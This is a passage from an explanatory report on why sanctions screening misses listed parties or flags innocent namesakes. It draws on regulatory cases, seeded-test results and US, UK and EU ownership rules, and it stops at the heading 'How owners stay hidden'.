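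Published accounts of one British case spell the same people's names differently. In April 2025 a London court convicted Dmitrii Ovsyannikov, a former governor of Sevastopol in Russian-occupied Crimea, of breaching sanctions. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Sentencing* (2025) uses that spelling, but has "Ovsiannikov" where it quotes the head of the National Crime Agency. The National Crime Agency (2025) calls his brother Alexei Owsjanikow, while the prosecutors call him Alexei Ovsyannikov. Russian surnames also take a feminine ending, which English writers sometimes drop. BBC News' *Former Putin-appointed governor guilty of breaching UK sanctions* (2025) gives his wife's surname as Ovsiannikova, while the prosecutors leave off the final "a".

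Arabic and Hebrew writing leaves out many vowel sounds, as OpenSanctions points out, so whoever writes a name in Latin letters has to supply them. The name محمد consists of four consonants, roughly m-h-m-d, and can correctly be written as Muhammad, Mohammed or Mohamed. Pronunciation also differs by region, so the same Arabic name becomes Jamal in Syria and Gamal in Egypt. In countries where French was the colonial language, people tend to write Rachid instead of Rashid.

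Transliteration can also make different names look the same. The unrelated Chinese surnames 张 and 章 both become Zhang in Latin letters. These problems would largely disappear if the list entry and the customer's documents both gave the name in its original script, but about 94% of the records that Smith and colleagues took from OpenSanctions have a main name in Latin letters.

Names also vary within a single script. Russians have a patronymic, a middle name formed from the father's first name, which foreign documents often omit. People in Spanish-speaking countries usually have two surnames and may use only one. Others change their names when they marry or emigrate. OpenSanctions gives the example of one man who appears in different records as "Mohammed Al-Fulan", "Mo Alfolan" and "Mike Fuller". Comparing spellings cannot link "Mohammed Al-Fulan" to "Mike Fuller", so screening can link them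 only if a record shows that the same man has used both names.

Only 13.8% of the OpenSanctions records that Smith and colleagues studied include an alias. The share may be higher on sanctions lists themselves, because OpenSanctions also covers politicians, ordinary companies and political posts, for which there is little reason to collect aliases.

Company names vary mostly in the legal form and how people translate it. According to OpenSanctions, the US list names one Russian firm as "LIMITED LIABILITY COMPANY PROMLOGISTIKA", with the Russian legal form translated in full. Another document might use the abbreviation LLC or its Russian equivalent, OOO. Only the last word of the listed name identifies the company. Software can ignore the legal form, but then it will treat ABC GmbH and ABC Limited as the same name, although one may be a German company and the other an unrelated British one.

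### The Bank of Scotland account

The Bank of Scotland penalty described earlier began with an ordinary transliteration difference. OFSI does not name the customer, but RTÉ's *Lloyds-owned Bank of Scotland fined for breaching UK's Russia sanctions* reports that a person familiar with the matter told Reuters it was Ovsyannikov. The dates and sums match those the prosecutors published.

On 6 February 2023 the customer, a British citizen, used a UK passport to open an account at Halifax, a division of Bank of Scotland. Compared with his entry on the UK sanctions list, the passport had one changed letter and one extra letter in his forename, one changed letter in his surname, and no middle name. OFSI describes the letter changes as common equivalents in translation from Russian to English. The bank's software raised no sanctions alert when he opened the account or in the next 18 days.

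OFSI found two causes of the failure and considered that fixing either one might have prevented it. The software did not treat the alternative letters as equivalent, and the list it searched did not contain enough alternative spellings. Commercial suppliers sell lists that add known spellings and other details to the official entries. Lloyds Banking Group, which owns Bank of Scotland and ran its compliance work, did not use a commercial list for sanctions screening, but it did use one to look for politically exposed persons (PEPs), people whose public positions make them a higher risk for corruption. That list contained the spelling on the passport.

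The PEP screening raised an alert on 7 February, the day before the first payment. Staff began to review it on 20 February and correctly identified the customer as a sanctioned person from news coverage. But the reviewer concluded that both the EU and the UK had removed him from their lists, when only the EU had done so. The bank had not explicitly instructed staff to pass every possible sanctions connection to its specialists, and the account stayed open. Staff recognised the mistake on 24 February, after an internal investigation of a related account.

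By then the bank had processed 24 payments worth £77,383.39. Twenty were payments out of the account and four were transfers in that totalled £76,000, of which £75,000 arrived between 20 and 24 February. The spelling difference allowed the customer to open the account, but nearly all the money came in after the review had started. Besides identifying him correctly, the reviewer needed to know which lists he was still on.

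OFSI would have set the penalty at £320,000 if the group had not reported the breach itself. It counted the group's failure to use the spelling it already had as an aggravating factor, and concluded that from 20 February the bank had reasonable cause to suspect a breach. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) advises other firms to ask whether their screening can cope with spelling variants, and to make sure that front-line staff know when to escalate a case and whom to contact. OFSI does not require firms to buy a commercial list, but it expects those with greater exposure to sanctions to improve on the official one somehow.

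### Apple and SIS d.o.o.

Apple missed a listed company because of a difference in punctuation or capital letters. The company, SIS, was a Slovenian software developer that had signed an agreement in 2008 to develop apps for Apple. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019) reports that OFAC put SIS and its majority owner, Savo Stjepanovic, on its main list on 24 February 2015 under a programme aimed at foreign drug traffickers. Apple compared the new entries with its list of app developers the same day and found no match.

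Apple later explained that its screening tool had failed to match "SIS DOO", the name in its own system, with "SIS d.o.o." on OFAC's list. "D.o.o." is the usual Slovenian abbreviation for a limited liability company. OFAC attributes the problem to capital letters, but its account also gives the list entry in capitals, as "SIS D.O.O.". If Apple's tool searched that form, the names differed only in their full stops.

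Apple could have found the match by comparing addresses or screening the account administrator's name, even if its tool had still misread the company's name. The address it held for SIS was the same as the one on the list. It also had Stjepanovic's full name, as the administrator of the SIS account, but it screened only the people its system labelled as developers. OFAC had also published the company's registration and tax numbers.

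The error then affected other accounts. During 2015 SIS transferred its apps to two other companies, one of which was formed several days after the listing. Apple allowed the transfers without staff oversight or further screening. In February 2017, after improving its screening tool, Apple identified SIS as a possible match and suspended payments to the account that one of the two companies had taken over, but it kept paying the other company for SIS's apps for several months.

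Apple made 47 payments connected with the apps while SIS was on the list, and collected $1,152,868 from customers who downloaded them. It agreed to pay $466,912 to settle the case. OFAC treated the violations as non-egregious and gave Apple credit for reporting them, but found that the repeated failures showed "reckless disregard for U.S. sanctions requirements". Apple has since changed its tool to handle differences in spelling, capitalization and country-specific company suffixes. It now also screens the people and banks that receive developers' money.

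### Different people with the same name

Allowing for more spellings makes it easier to find listed parties, but it also matches more people who merely share their names. For example, OpenSanctions' older program scored the two men called Khalid Mehmood from the previous section, both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons, at 0.98. Smith and colleagues reproduce their records, which also list the same country and addresses in the same province, Punjab.

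Two details separate the men, and the father's name is weaker evidence than the national identity number. One father appears as Muhammad Khan and the other as Haji Muhammad. "Haji" is a title for someone who has made the pilgrimage to Mecca, so both records might refer to the same father. If each identity number has a 99% chance of being correct, two records of the same man will disagree about 2% of the time, so a disagreement makes the odds of a match about 50 times lower. A matching program therefore has to count conflicts heavily enough to outweigh an identical name. A search that also covered Mahmood and Mahmud, two other common spellings, would find more people with the same name to rule out.

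The American case *TransUnion v. Ramirez* shows what can happen when a screening product wrongly flags someone. In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in California with his wife to buy a car. The dealership ran a credit check through TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit-reporting companies. TransUnion stated on the front page of its report that his name matched one on OFAC's list. The salesman told him he was on "a terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020). His wife eventually bought it in her own name.

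The report contained good evidence that the match was false. It named two listed men, Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera, born in the 1960s. Ramirez was born in 1976 and had the middle initial L. The dealership had sent TransUnion his full name, date of birth, Social Security number and address, according to Plaintiff Magazine, but the software TransUnion used compared only first and last names. To match other information, such as tax liens and bankruptcies, TransUnion required at least one more identifier.

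TransUnion already knew about the problem. In August 2010 a federal appeals court had upheld a jury's verdict for Sandra Cortez, another customer with a false alert, and suggested comparing dates of birth. That October, OFAC officials warned TransUnion that a product without "rudimentary checks to avoid false positive reporting" could harm innocent people. TransUnion changed its alerts from "match" to "potential match". It also began to require an exact match on first and last names, which cut its false-positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%.

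That change reduced false alerts but was likely to cause more misses. Exact matching cannot distinguish between people who have the same name, and it fails to find a listed person whose name appears under another correct spelling. Comparing dates of birth would have ruled out both men in Ramirez's report without narrowing the search for names. The product's benefit is also unclear because, as the Ninth Circuit noted, TransUnion presented no data showing that any of its alerts had been correct.

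When Ramirez phoned TransUnion, its staff repeatedly told him that his report had no alert. The company then sent him a copy of the report that omitted the alert, followed by a separate letter that described him as a potential match but did not explain how to dispute this. He cancelled a family holiday abroad, consulted a lawyer and finally got TransUnion to delete the alert.

TransUnion sent similar letters to 8,184 other people between January and July 2011. They had all asked for copies of their own credit reports, so the number of people with false alerts was probably higher. A jury awarded the group about $60 million, which the Ninth Circuit reduced to about $40 million. In 2021 the Supreme Court overturned that award by five votes to four. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue* (2021) reported the court's holding that only 1,853 of the group had suffered "a concrete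 harm", because TransUnion had given their reports to other businesses. The remaining 6,332 could not recover damages for an alert that had stayed in TransUnion's files.

### How a namesake can hide a listed party

An innocent namesake can also lead a reviewer to miss a listed party. Suppose that screening software correctly raises an alert about a customer, and the reviewer looks up the customer's name online. The reviewer finds a dentist with a long career, a different date of birth from the one on the list and no connection to the sanctioned country, and so clears the customer. Everything in the file may be true of the dentist, but only the name connects the dentist to the customer.

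The scoring method from the previous section shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the customer is the listed person, and that a listed person's own documents disagree with the list on date of birth 3% of the time. If the customer's passport gives a different date, the chance that the customer is the listed person falls to about 3%. If the different date instead comes from an online profile that is equally likely to belong to the customer or to an unlisted namesake, the chance falls only to about 34%. Clearing customers because "date of birth does not match" would be reasonable in the first case, but in the second, about one in three of those cleared would be a listed person.

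A fact about a person or company helps clear a customer only if something besides the name shows that they are the same. For a person, this might be a passport that the bank has checked. For a company, it might be a registration number that appears on both the contract and the official register. The purchasing agent in the earlier example found a clean record for Corvane Marine Supply Ltd, but only the name connected that company to the invoice.

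Merging two people's records can produce the same error before a reviewer sees the case. Both Khalid Mehmoods are on Pakistan's list. Suppose a screening system merged their entries and kept only the first man's identity number. If the second man then applied for an account, his number would conflict with the one on the merged entry, giving a reviewer a seemingly strong reason to clear him even though he is on the list. The format that OpenSanctions uses can hold several values in one field, so it could keep both numbers. But if Pakistan later removed one of the men from its list, somebody would have to work out which details in the merged entry belonged to him.

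These errors are hard to find afterwards because the file records an investigation and a specific reason for clearing the alert. An auditor would need to check where each fact came from as well as whether it was accurate.

### Which identifiers can settle a match

The best identifier depends on the problem with the name. In each case above, the records already held a detail that could have prevented the error.

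| Case | Why the name misled | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of Scotland | Different letters and a missing middle name | The passport spelling, which was in the bank's PEP list |
| Apple | Different punctuation or capitals in the legal ending | The company's address and its owner's name, which Apple held |
| Khalid Mehmood | Two listed men with identical names | The national identity numbers in both records |
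| Sergio Ramirez | A shared first name and surname | The dates of birth in the credit report |

These examples probably make the problem look easier than it is, because regulators and courts are more likely to act against a company that ignored information it already had. If a company pays a listed party and nothing in its files could have revealed the connection, the mistake may never be discovered.

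Some identifiers, such as passport numbers, are better for confirming a match than for ruling one out. Two records with the same passport number almost certainly describe the same person, but different numbers are much weaker evidence that they describe different people, because people renew their passports and may hold more than one. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, Ovsyannikov had both a Russian passport and a British one. If a list gave only the Russian number, his British passport would appear to contradict it. A date of birth does not change, so clearly conflicting dates are stronger evidence that the records describe different people. Comparing dates still requires accurate and complete records, and the credit report in the Ramirez case gave one listed man's year of birth only as "196*".

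A difference in country is a particularly poor reason to clear an alert. Smith and colleagues counted 12,453 pairs of records that described the same party but had no country in common. People move and hold several nationalities, and one source may list where a company is registered while another lists where it trades. Registration and tax numbers are more useful for companies, if both records refer to the same country's register.

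Many records have few details to compare. The median record in the data that Smith and colleagues studied has five completed fields, and at least a quarter have four or fewer. The data also cover companies, ships and political posts, so these figures do not measure how often people on sanctions lists lack a date of birth. Each Khalid Mehmood record also has five completed fields: a name, a father's name, an identity number, an address and a country. Without the identity number, it would have been much harder to tell the two men apart.

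Information about the customer can be just as sparse. A bank opening an account can ask for a passport and a date of birth, but a firm screening a payment may have only a name and perhaps a country, as OpenSanctions notes. Most invoices between businesses in the EU must include the supplier's name, address and VAT number, but they don't have to identify its owners or give anyone's date of birth. The United States has no general equivalent of this requirement. There seem to be no published figures on how often invoices lack a usable identifier.

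An identifier helps only if both the list entry and the invoice include it. If half of all list entries and half of all invoices included a company registration number, independently of each other, a payer could compare the numbers in only a quarter of cases. Fuller lists would help, but a payer can already fill in a number missing from an invoice by asking the supplier for it and checking it against the official register before sending the money.

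## How often sanctions screening misses a listed party

Nobody knows what share of listed parties get past firms' screening systems. A firm that misses a listed party has no record of the miss, because the party appears in its files as an ordinary customer. Regulators instead test firms' systems by entering names from sanctions lists and counting how many raise an alert. In the tests with published percentages, systems missed roughly 3% to 17% of names spelled exactly as on the list, and 6% to 30% of names with small changes.

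### Why the true miss rate is unknown

Firms discover some misses later, when they review old transactions or learn something new about a customer. British financial firms report many of these to their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to the FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), 35% of the suspected breaches reported in 2025 involved activity from before that year. Firms took an average of 116 days to report a potential breach after identifying it. These reports cover only the misses that somebody noticed, and there is no total number of listed parties to compare them with.

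The number of listed parties that firms catch can't be used to work out how many they miss. In 2024–25, 81% of the firms that sent the FCA a financial-crime return screened their customers repeatedly. Of those firms, 95% had found no true match among their customers since 2022, and 98% had found none among the payments they screened. Most of them may have had no listed customers, but the figures would be the same if some had listed customers and missed them.

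Suppose 50 firms out of 1,000 each find one listed customer and the rest find none. If screening catches 90% of listed customers, the firms have missed about six, and if it catches half, they have missed 50. Their returns to the regulator would be identical in both cases.

### How regulators test screening systems

In a seeded test, the tester knows in advance which names should raise an alert. Herquin, Smith and Hodgson, in *2021 Thematic Review*, describe one that the Guernsey Financial Services Commission arranged for 21 firms, most of them banks. The test file contained 10,100 names:

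- 5,000 names of listed people and companies, exactly as they appear on the lists
- 5,000 listed names with one change each, such as a missing letter, a replaced letter or a missing word
- 100 names that were not on any list

The last group measured false alerts. Without it, a system could get a perfect score by raising an alert for every name.

Hong Kong's banking regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), ran a similar test with exact and altered names in 2017. McGlynn (2018), in *Seminar on Thematic Review of AIs' Sanctions Screening Systems*, explains that the exact names showed whether each bank's copy of the lists was complete, while the altered names tested its matching rules and thresholds. A system that misses an exact name probably lacks the entry or cannot process it, so a looser threshold may not help.

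### What the tests found

The table gives the published percentages. The South African figures come from AML Analytics (2025), a company that runs these tests for regulators. They cover the 30 firms in its first such project. The global benchmarks come from the *Sanctions Screening Testing Thematic Review* (2021) by the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), which tested 30 institutions in September 2020 but published only the benchmarks it compared them with.

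| Test | Type of screening | Exact names | Altered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 2014 | Overall average | 83% found | 70% found |
| Global benchmark, July 2020 | Customers | 97% found | 91% found |
| Global benchmark, July 2020 | Payments | 96% found | 92% found |
| Guernsey, 2021 | Customers | 96% found | 84% found |
| Guernsey, 2021 | Payments | 97% found | 94% found |
| UK, published May 2026 | Overall | 90% of alerts correct | 75% of alerts correct |

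In Guernsey, a single change to a name raised the miss rate in customer screening from 4% to 16%. Each test used different firms and probably different names and alterations, so the rows don't show a trend over time.

The British figures are also harder to interpret. The FCA writes that 90% of the "alerts raised during testing" correctly identified the listed party when the name was exact, and 75% when it had minor spelling variations. Taken literally, these percentages leave out every name that raised no alert. If 1,000 test names produced 800 alerts and 720 were correct, 90% of the alerts would be correct, but the systems would have missed 28% of the names. The FCA gives the 90% figure as evidence that firms were generally good at finding exact names, so it probably means that firms found 90% of those names. On that reading, the miss rate rose from 10% to 25% when the spelling varied slightly.

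Averages can also hide very poor systems. Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA (2026), tested 17 banks and payment firms during 2025 and published grades instead of percentages. Most firms detected exact names well, but four did poorly. When names were altered, only seven firms achieved good results in customer screening and five in payment screening. A business that gives its purchasing agent access to a screening system needs to know how that particular system performs, which it can't reliably infer from a national average.

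Other regulators reached more favourable conclusions. Jersey's financial regulator, the JFSC, reported in 2023 that 19 of the 23 firms it tested had no significant failings. Hong Kong's regulator, the HKMA, issued its *Thematic Review of Sanctions Screening Systems* (2026) as a circular on 16 March. According to Clifford Chance's *International Regulatory Update* (2026), a law firm's digest, the review's main finding was that banks' systems generally comply with the rules and operate within industry benchmarks. This finding compares the banks with other firms, and the benchmark itself may be modest, since a system that exactly matched the 2020 benchmark for customer screening would still miss about 9% of altered names.

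AML Analytics' *Sanctions Screening Regulatory Requirements in 2026* summarises reviews that two more regulators published that year. Gibraltar's gambling regulator found that performance on altered names was "significantly weaker", and that some firms missed even exact entries. The UAE's Capital Market Authority tested 46 systems, which performed well on exact matches but less consistently on alternative forms of a name, including different Latin spellings of Arabic names.

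Much of this evidence depends on one company, AML Analytics, which ran the Jersey tests and reports that it has tested more than 1,700 systems for over 1,000 regulated firms since 2014 (AML Analytics, 2026). It sells testing, so it has a commercial interest in persuading firms that they need more of it. Its results may still be accurate, but few outsiders can check them or try a different method on the same systems.

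### How test names differ from real ones

A system could do well on these tests and still miss many ordinary transliterations, because the altered names are not a sample of the names that listed parties actually use. In Guernsey each name had only one change, and changing one letter in a 20-letter name leaves 95% of it intact. The name on the passport in the Bank of Scotland case had three letter differences and no middle name. "Muhammad Khan" and "Mohamed Khan" also differ by three edits.

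The tests could also make screening look worse than it is, because some listed parties use exactly the name on the list. If 90% of the listed customers who approached Guernsey's firms used the exact name, and the rest had names like the altered ones, the firms would miss about 5% of them. If only 10% used the exact name, the firms would miss about 15%. There seem to be no published figures on what share of listed customers use the exact name.

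Screening may also perform better in tests than in normal operation. The Finnish firms ran the names through test environments that had to mimic their live systems. This is a reasonable way to check matching rules, but it would not reveal that a live system had stopped receiving some of the firm's payments. The JFSC explicitly excluded data validation and alert review from its test, so a listed party counted as found once the software raised an alert, whatever a reviewer might have done next.

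### A search of real customer records

For its *Thematic Review on Compliance with Screening Against UAE Local List* (2026), the UAE's central bank (CBUAE) also used real customer records instead of invented names. It collected the customer records of every bank it licenses and screened them itself, comparing about 15 million with the 290 names on the UAE's own list and 15.72 million with the 1,000 names on the UN list.

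The first search produced 15 matches and the second produced five, two of them on only part of a name. The banks had already identified all 20 and restricted the accounts. Two of the 15 later turned out to be false. Both involved the same listed name and had matched only on name and nationality.

This is the closest thing to a count of real misses, and it found none. But the central bank could find only names very close to listed ones, because it compared full names by edit distance and required at least 90% similarity for the UAE list and 95% for the UN list. A 20-character name could therefore differ by at most two edits in the UAE search and one in the UN search. "Muhammad Khan" and "Mohamed Khan" are only 77% similar, so neither search would have connected them. The results are good evidence that UAE banks catch near-exact matches, but they provide little evidence about customers whose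 names differ more from the listed ones.

### Why deployed systems miss listed parties

The FCA found that weak screening and poor handling of alerts were the most common causes of the breaches firms reported. It doesn't give a percentage for each cause, so readers can't rank them reliably.

Some misses result from matching settings. One British retail bank processed payments for a newly listed person because its phonetic and spelling rules did not recognise legitimate variants of the name. A wholesale bank's filter matched ship names only if they had a prefix or a particular format, so it missed simpler forms. In Jersey, four firms had failings in the tests; one was not using approximate matching, and the other three were running outdated versions of their screening tools.

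AML Analytics quotes the Gibraltar regulator's finding that the same screening technology produced "materially different results" depending on how firms had configured it. A company that connects an agent to the same product a high-scoring bank uses could therefore still get much worse results than the bank.

A firm can miss a listed party because the entry is missing from its copy of the list, and better matching rules cannot fix that. In Finland, eight of the 17 firms had systems that detected names on the country's own asset-freeze list poorly or not at all. The test included only nine of those names, so these failures had little effect on the overall scores. The FCA found errors and omissions in lists from outside suppliers. It also found firms that had excluded whole categories of entries and could not show that senior managers had recently reviewed the decision.

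A complete list can still be out of date. About two-thirds of the firms in the FCA's proactive work updated their lists within a day of a change. Eight Finnish firms reported updating theirs within 24 hours, but FIN-FSA considers even that delay risky, because EU sanctions apply from the moment of publication and the risk that a listed party will move its money is usually highest immediately afterwards. An agent paying a supplier on the afternoon it was listed could check the previous day's list and find no match.

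Other entries are on the list, but the software cannot process them properly. The FCA found systems that excluded one-word names and names containing digits by default. Some long names exceeded a character limit and failed without raising an alert. Titles also caused trouble by lowering the similarity score. By edit distance, "Haji Muhammad Khan" and "Muhammad Khan" are only 72% similar, so a firm with an 80% threshold would miss the match even though the names differ only by an honorific.

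Poor customer data can have the same effect. Some firms' records had no date of birth, or had a placeholder date that staff had entered. Software may treat the placeholder as a real date of birth that conflicts with the one on the list.

Some payments never reach the screening system. At one wholesale bank, a failed connection between two internal systems left a set of transactions unscreened for an extended period, and routine monitoring didn't detect the failure. A retail bank screened a payment when first processing it, but not when it came back shortly after the original sender was added to the sanctions list. The bank returned the money to the sender when it should have frozen it. In the JFSC's survey of 65 firms, 19 did not check that their data feeds included everything they needed to screen.

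These failures are a particular problem for an agent that calls a screening service and acts on the reply. An empty reply may mean that the service found no similar name on a current list, or that it could not process the name. The agent cannot tell which unless the service reports errors separately.

Outsourcing is associated with worse results, though it may not cause them. More than half of the Finnish firms paid an outside company to maintain their screening systems, and these firms found fewer exact and altered names than the others. Smaller firms may be more likely to outsource and may also have less expertise, which could explain some of the difference. But other evidence suggests that relying on suppliers causes problems. The CBUAE found institutions that used software on its default settings and understood little of what it could do. In several of the FCA's cases, firms needed their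 supplier to explain why a type of name had raised no alert.

Finally, a reviewer can wrongly clear a correct alert. The FCA describes analysts at a wholesale bank who skipped mandatory escalation steps because they were under pressure to meet internal targets. They missed the connection between a customer's salary payments and ships belonging to a listed person. Many firms would struggle to notice such mistakes. Of the 65 firms in the Jersey survey, 25 did not monitor matches that staff had dismissed, and 22 did no quality checks on screening results.

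Seeded tests usually stop at the alert, so their published miss rates don't count listed parties whose alerts reviewers wrongly clear. If reviewers wrongly cleared one in 20 of the alerts that Guernsey's customer screening raised for altered names, the miss rate would rise from 16% to 20%.

### False alerts and overworked reviewers

There are few reliable public figures on false alerts. Guernsey and Jersey both measured how many alerts the systems raised, but their summaries give no rate. Kim and Yang's estimate that over 90% of alerts are false, mentioned earlier, is probably the best general figure, and at least comes from a research paper. Many of the other percentages come from companies that sell screening software and have a commercial reason to emphasise the problem.

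The FCA's figures suggest that the share of alerts judged false is often higher than 90%. 95% of firms had found no true customer match since 2022, which means their reviewers had judged every customer alert they resolved in that time to be false. Some of those judgements may have been wrong.

The UAE search shows the base-rate effect among real customers. Excluding the two false matches, it found 18 matching records among about 15 million, or roughly one in 800,000. If a system found all 18 and wrongly raised an alert for one in every 1,000 other customers, reviewers would receive about 15,000 false alerts. A reviewer who cleared every alert without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time but would miss every listed party. Firms that also screen against American, British and EU lists would probably find more true matches, but they would also have more false ones to review.

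A large number of false alerts can therefore cause misses. The CBUAE warned that institutions tuning their systems to catch as much as possible could exhaust their reviewers, who might then overlook true matches or let alerts pile up. In Britain, 44% of firms told the FCA that they resolved customer alerts within one working day on average, while over a quarter took three to five days. If the account stays open during a delay, prohibited payments can go through. At one retail bank, the system raised alerts about a newly listed person, but the bank released transactions before staff had restricted the account.

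Some banks now use AI in screening, partly to make the work more manageable. *Regulatory feedback and updates* (2026), a set of HKMA slides, lists quality checks and explainable logic among its points for these banks. The published cases do not show how quickly errors increase with the workload, whether people or software clear the alerts. Regulators could measure this by placing known true matches among a firm's ordinary alerts and counting how many its reviewers clear.

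## Companies that are barred because of who owns them

Even a screening system that found every listed name would miss some companies that a firm may not pay. An asset freeze extends from a listed party to the companies it owns and, in the UK and the EU, to companies it controls. Many of these companies are not on any list. A purchasing agent can identify such a supplier correctly, search for its exact name, find no match and still make a prohibited payment. The seeded tests described earlier do not measure these misses, because every name in them that should raise an alert comes from a list.

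### OFAC's 50 Percent Rule

OFAC treats a company as blocked if one or more blocked persons together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. It introduced this 50 Percent Rule in 2008 and began adding together the stakes of different owners in 2014. If listed person P owns 30% of a company and listed person Q owns 20%, the company is blocked, even if P and Q are unconnected. The freeze then applies to the company as if it were on the list.

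OFAC counts an indirect stake, held through another company, only if blocked persons own at least 50% of that other company. The other company is then blocked itself, and its whole stake counts.

Suppose P owns 50% of company A, and A owns 50% of company B. The rule blocks A, so it counts A's full 50% of B and blocks B too, even though multiplying the two stakes gives P only 25% of B. If B owned half of another company, the rule would also block that company, where P's multiplied share would be 12.5%.

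A firm isn't always blocked when P's multiplied share is 25%. If P owns 25% of each of two holding companies, and they each own half of a trading firm, P's multiplied share of the firm is again 25%. But neither holding company is blocked, so their stakes don't count and the rule doesn't block the firm. The table shows these cases and two mixed ones.

| Who owns what | P's share by multiplication | Result under the rule |
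|---|---|---|
| P owns 50% of A, and A owns 50% of B | 25% of B | B is blocked |
| P owns 25% of A and 25% of B, and each of them owns 50% of C | 25% of C | C is not blocked |
| P owns 50% of A and 10% of B, and A owns 40% of B | 30% of B | B is blocked, because 10% + 40% = 50% |
| P owns 50% of A and 25% of B, and each of them owns 25% of C | 18.75% of C | C is not blocked, because only A's 25% counts |

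To apply the rule to a payee, someone has to trace the owners upwards and then add up the stakes downwards:

1. List the payee's direct owners and the size of each stake.
2. Do the same for every owner that is itself a company, and continue until each line ends with a person, a government or a company with no large shareholders.
3. Screen every name on the chart and mark the listed parties as blocked.
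4. For each company, add up the direct stakes that blocked owners hold. If the total is 50% or more, mark that company as blocked too.
5. Repeat step 4 until it marks no new companies, then see whether the payee is among those marked.

Suppose the agent in the earlier example has correctly identified its supplier as Corvane Marine Supply Ltd. Tarn Holdings owns 60% of Corvane, and Corvane's manager owns the rest. A pension fund owns 50% of Tarn, P owns 35%, and Oske Trading owns 15%. Q owns all of Oske.

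Q's stake blocks Oske. P's 35% and Oske's 15% then add up to 50% of Tarn, which blocks Tarn, and Tarn's 60% blocks Corvane. An agent that screened only Corvane, Tarn and the manager would find nothing, because the listed names are one and two levels above Tarn. The agent also has to match every name on the chart to a real person or company, which raises the spelling and namesake problems already described. A mistake about P would change the answer for every company below P.

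Ownership percentages can show that a company is blocked, but not that it is safe to deal with. Under the 50 Percent Rule, a company isn't blocked just because a listed person controls it. But the law firm Davis Polk notes that such a company may be acting as an intermediary for the listed person, in which case paying it can be a prohibited indirect dealing.

On 31 March 2026 OFAC issued guidance on sham transactions that tells businesses to look "beyond legal formalities to underlying practical and economic realities". Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* describes the rule as now the minimum for ownership checks, no longer the maximum. If P gave the 35% stake in Tarn to a nephew but kept collecting the profits from it, the new share register would do little to protect anyone who paid Corvane.

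### Ownership and control in the UK and the EU

British law has a higher ownership threshold but a much broader test of control. According to HM Treasury's *Ownership and Control Test in UK Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2026), the freeze covers a company if a listed person holds more than 50% of its shares or votes, or has the right to appoint or remove a majority of its board. A stake of exactly 50% is not enough, so in the chain where P owns half of A and A owns half of B, the shareholdings alone would not bring either company under the British freeze.

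Britain also does not normally add up the stakes of different listed people. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls this a critical difference between the two systems in its summary of guidance that OFAC and OFSI published jointly in June 2026. P's 30% and Q's 20% would therefore block a company for an American payer but usually not for a British one, unless P and Q had an arrangement to act together or there was other evidence of control.

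The control test covers any company whose affairs a listed person could reasonably be expected to direct if they chose to, "by whatever means". Nobody has to show that the person has done so. HM Treasury gives the example of a founder who, after being listed, transfers all the shares in a company to three associates and resigns as a director. Public filings show only the associates, and the board appears to make its own decisions. But an older shareholder agreement still lets the founder replace most of the directors at any time by written notice, so the freeze covers the company.

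Family or personal influence can also amount to control, and it is unclear how far the test reaches. In *Mints v National Bank Trust* (2023), the Court of Appeal remarked that, if the test is read literally, Vladimir Putin might control every company in Russia. The decision did not depend on this remark, and the government later published guidance rejecting such a broad presumption.

Firms told OFSI that the test is hard to apply. OFSI's *Ownership and control*, a bulletin on the 42 responses to its consultation, reports that the problem arises most often with Russian sanctions, state-linked companies, politically connected people and trusts. The test remains in force while the government reviews it. The government is considering whether to add sanctioned owners' stakes together and lower the ownership threshold to "50% or more", which OFSI's *Call for evidence on ownership and control in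 financial sanctions regulations* (2026) describes as the EU and US approach.

The EU combines a 50% ownership threshold with a control test. If a listed party owns or controls a company, the authorities presume that money paid to the company will reach that party. According to the barristers' chambers 3VB (2026), a payer can rebut this presumption with evidence about the particular case, such as effective firewalls that keep the listed person out of daily operations and away from the company's money. It is unsettled whether British courts would recognise a similar presumption, and 3VB think it would fit awkwardly with the wording of the British regulations.

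| Situation | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| P owns exactly 50% | Blocked | Covered unless the payer rebuts the presumption | Not covered by ownership alone |
| P owns 30% and Q owns 20% | Blocked | Covered unless the payer rebuts the presumption | Not normally covered |
| P owns no shares but can replace most of the board | Not blocked by the 50 Percent Rule alone | Covered unless the payer rebuts the presumption | Covered |

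A payment that falls under several countries' laws has to pass each country's test. Software that stores a single yes-or-no answer to "owned by a sanctioned party" will be wrong under at least one country's law in each of these rows. It would be safer to store the ownership percentages and the evidence of control, then work out the answer separately for each country.

### Export controls and the Affiliates Rule

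American export-control lists have traditionally applied only to the companies they name. An unlisted subsidiary of a company on the Entity List could therefore buy controlled goods without the licence its parent needed, although an exporter who knew the goods were going on to the parent would still need one. The law firm Fenwick contrasts these lists with OFAC's approach, which extends restrictions to the companies a listed party owns.

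The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap on 29 September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule. According to International Trade Insights (2025), a legal blog, the rule extended the Entity List's licence requirements to any company in which one or more listed entities owned at least 50%. The consultancy Comsure adds that a smaller stake, or a shared board member, became a warning sign calling for further checks. Exporters also had to establish who owned a customer before exporting to it. If they couldn't determine the ownership percentage, they had to resolve the question some other way or apply for a licence.

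The rule was in force for only six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal in which China suspended new export controls on rare earths, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) warned exporters in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that the rule was due to return automatically when the year ended. Shortly before that date, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

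As of early December 2026, majority ownership by a company on the Entity List does not by itself create a licence requirement, but it will from January unless BIS acts again. An agent that arranges exports needs to check the rule's status on the day of shipment, because an order it accepts in December could require a licence by the time the goods are ready. The suspension does not affect OFAC's 50 Percent Rule.

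### How owners stay hidden

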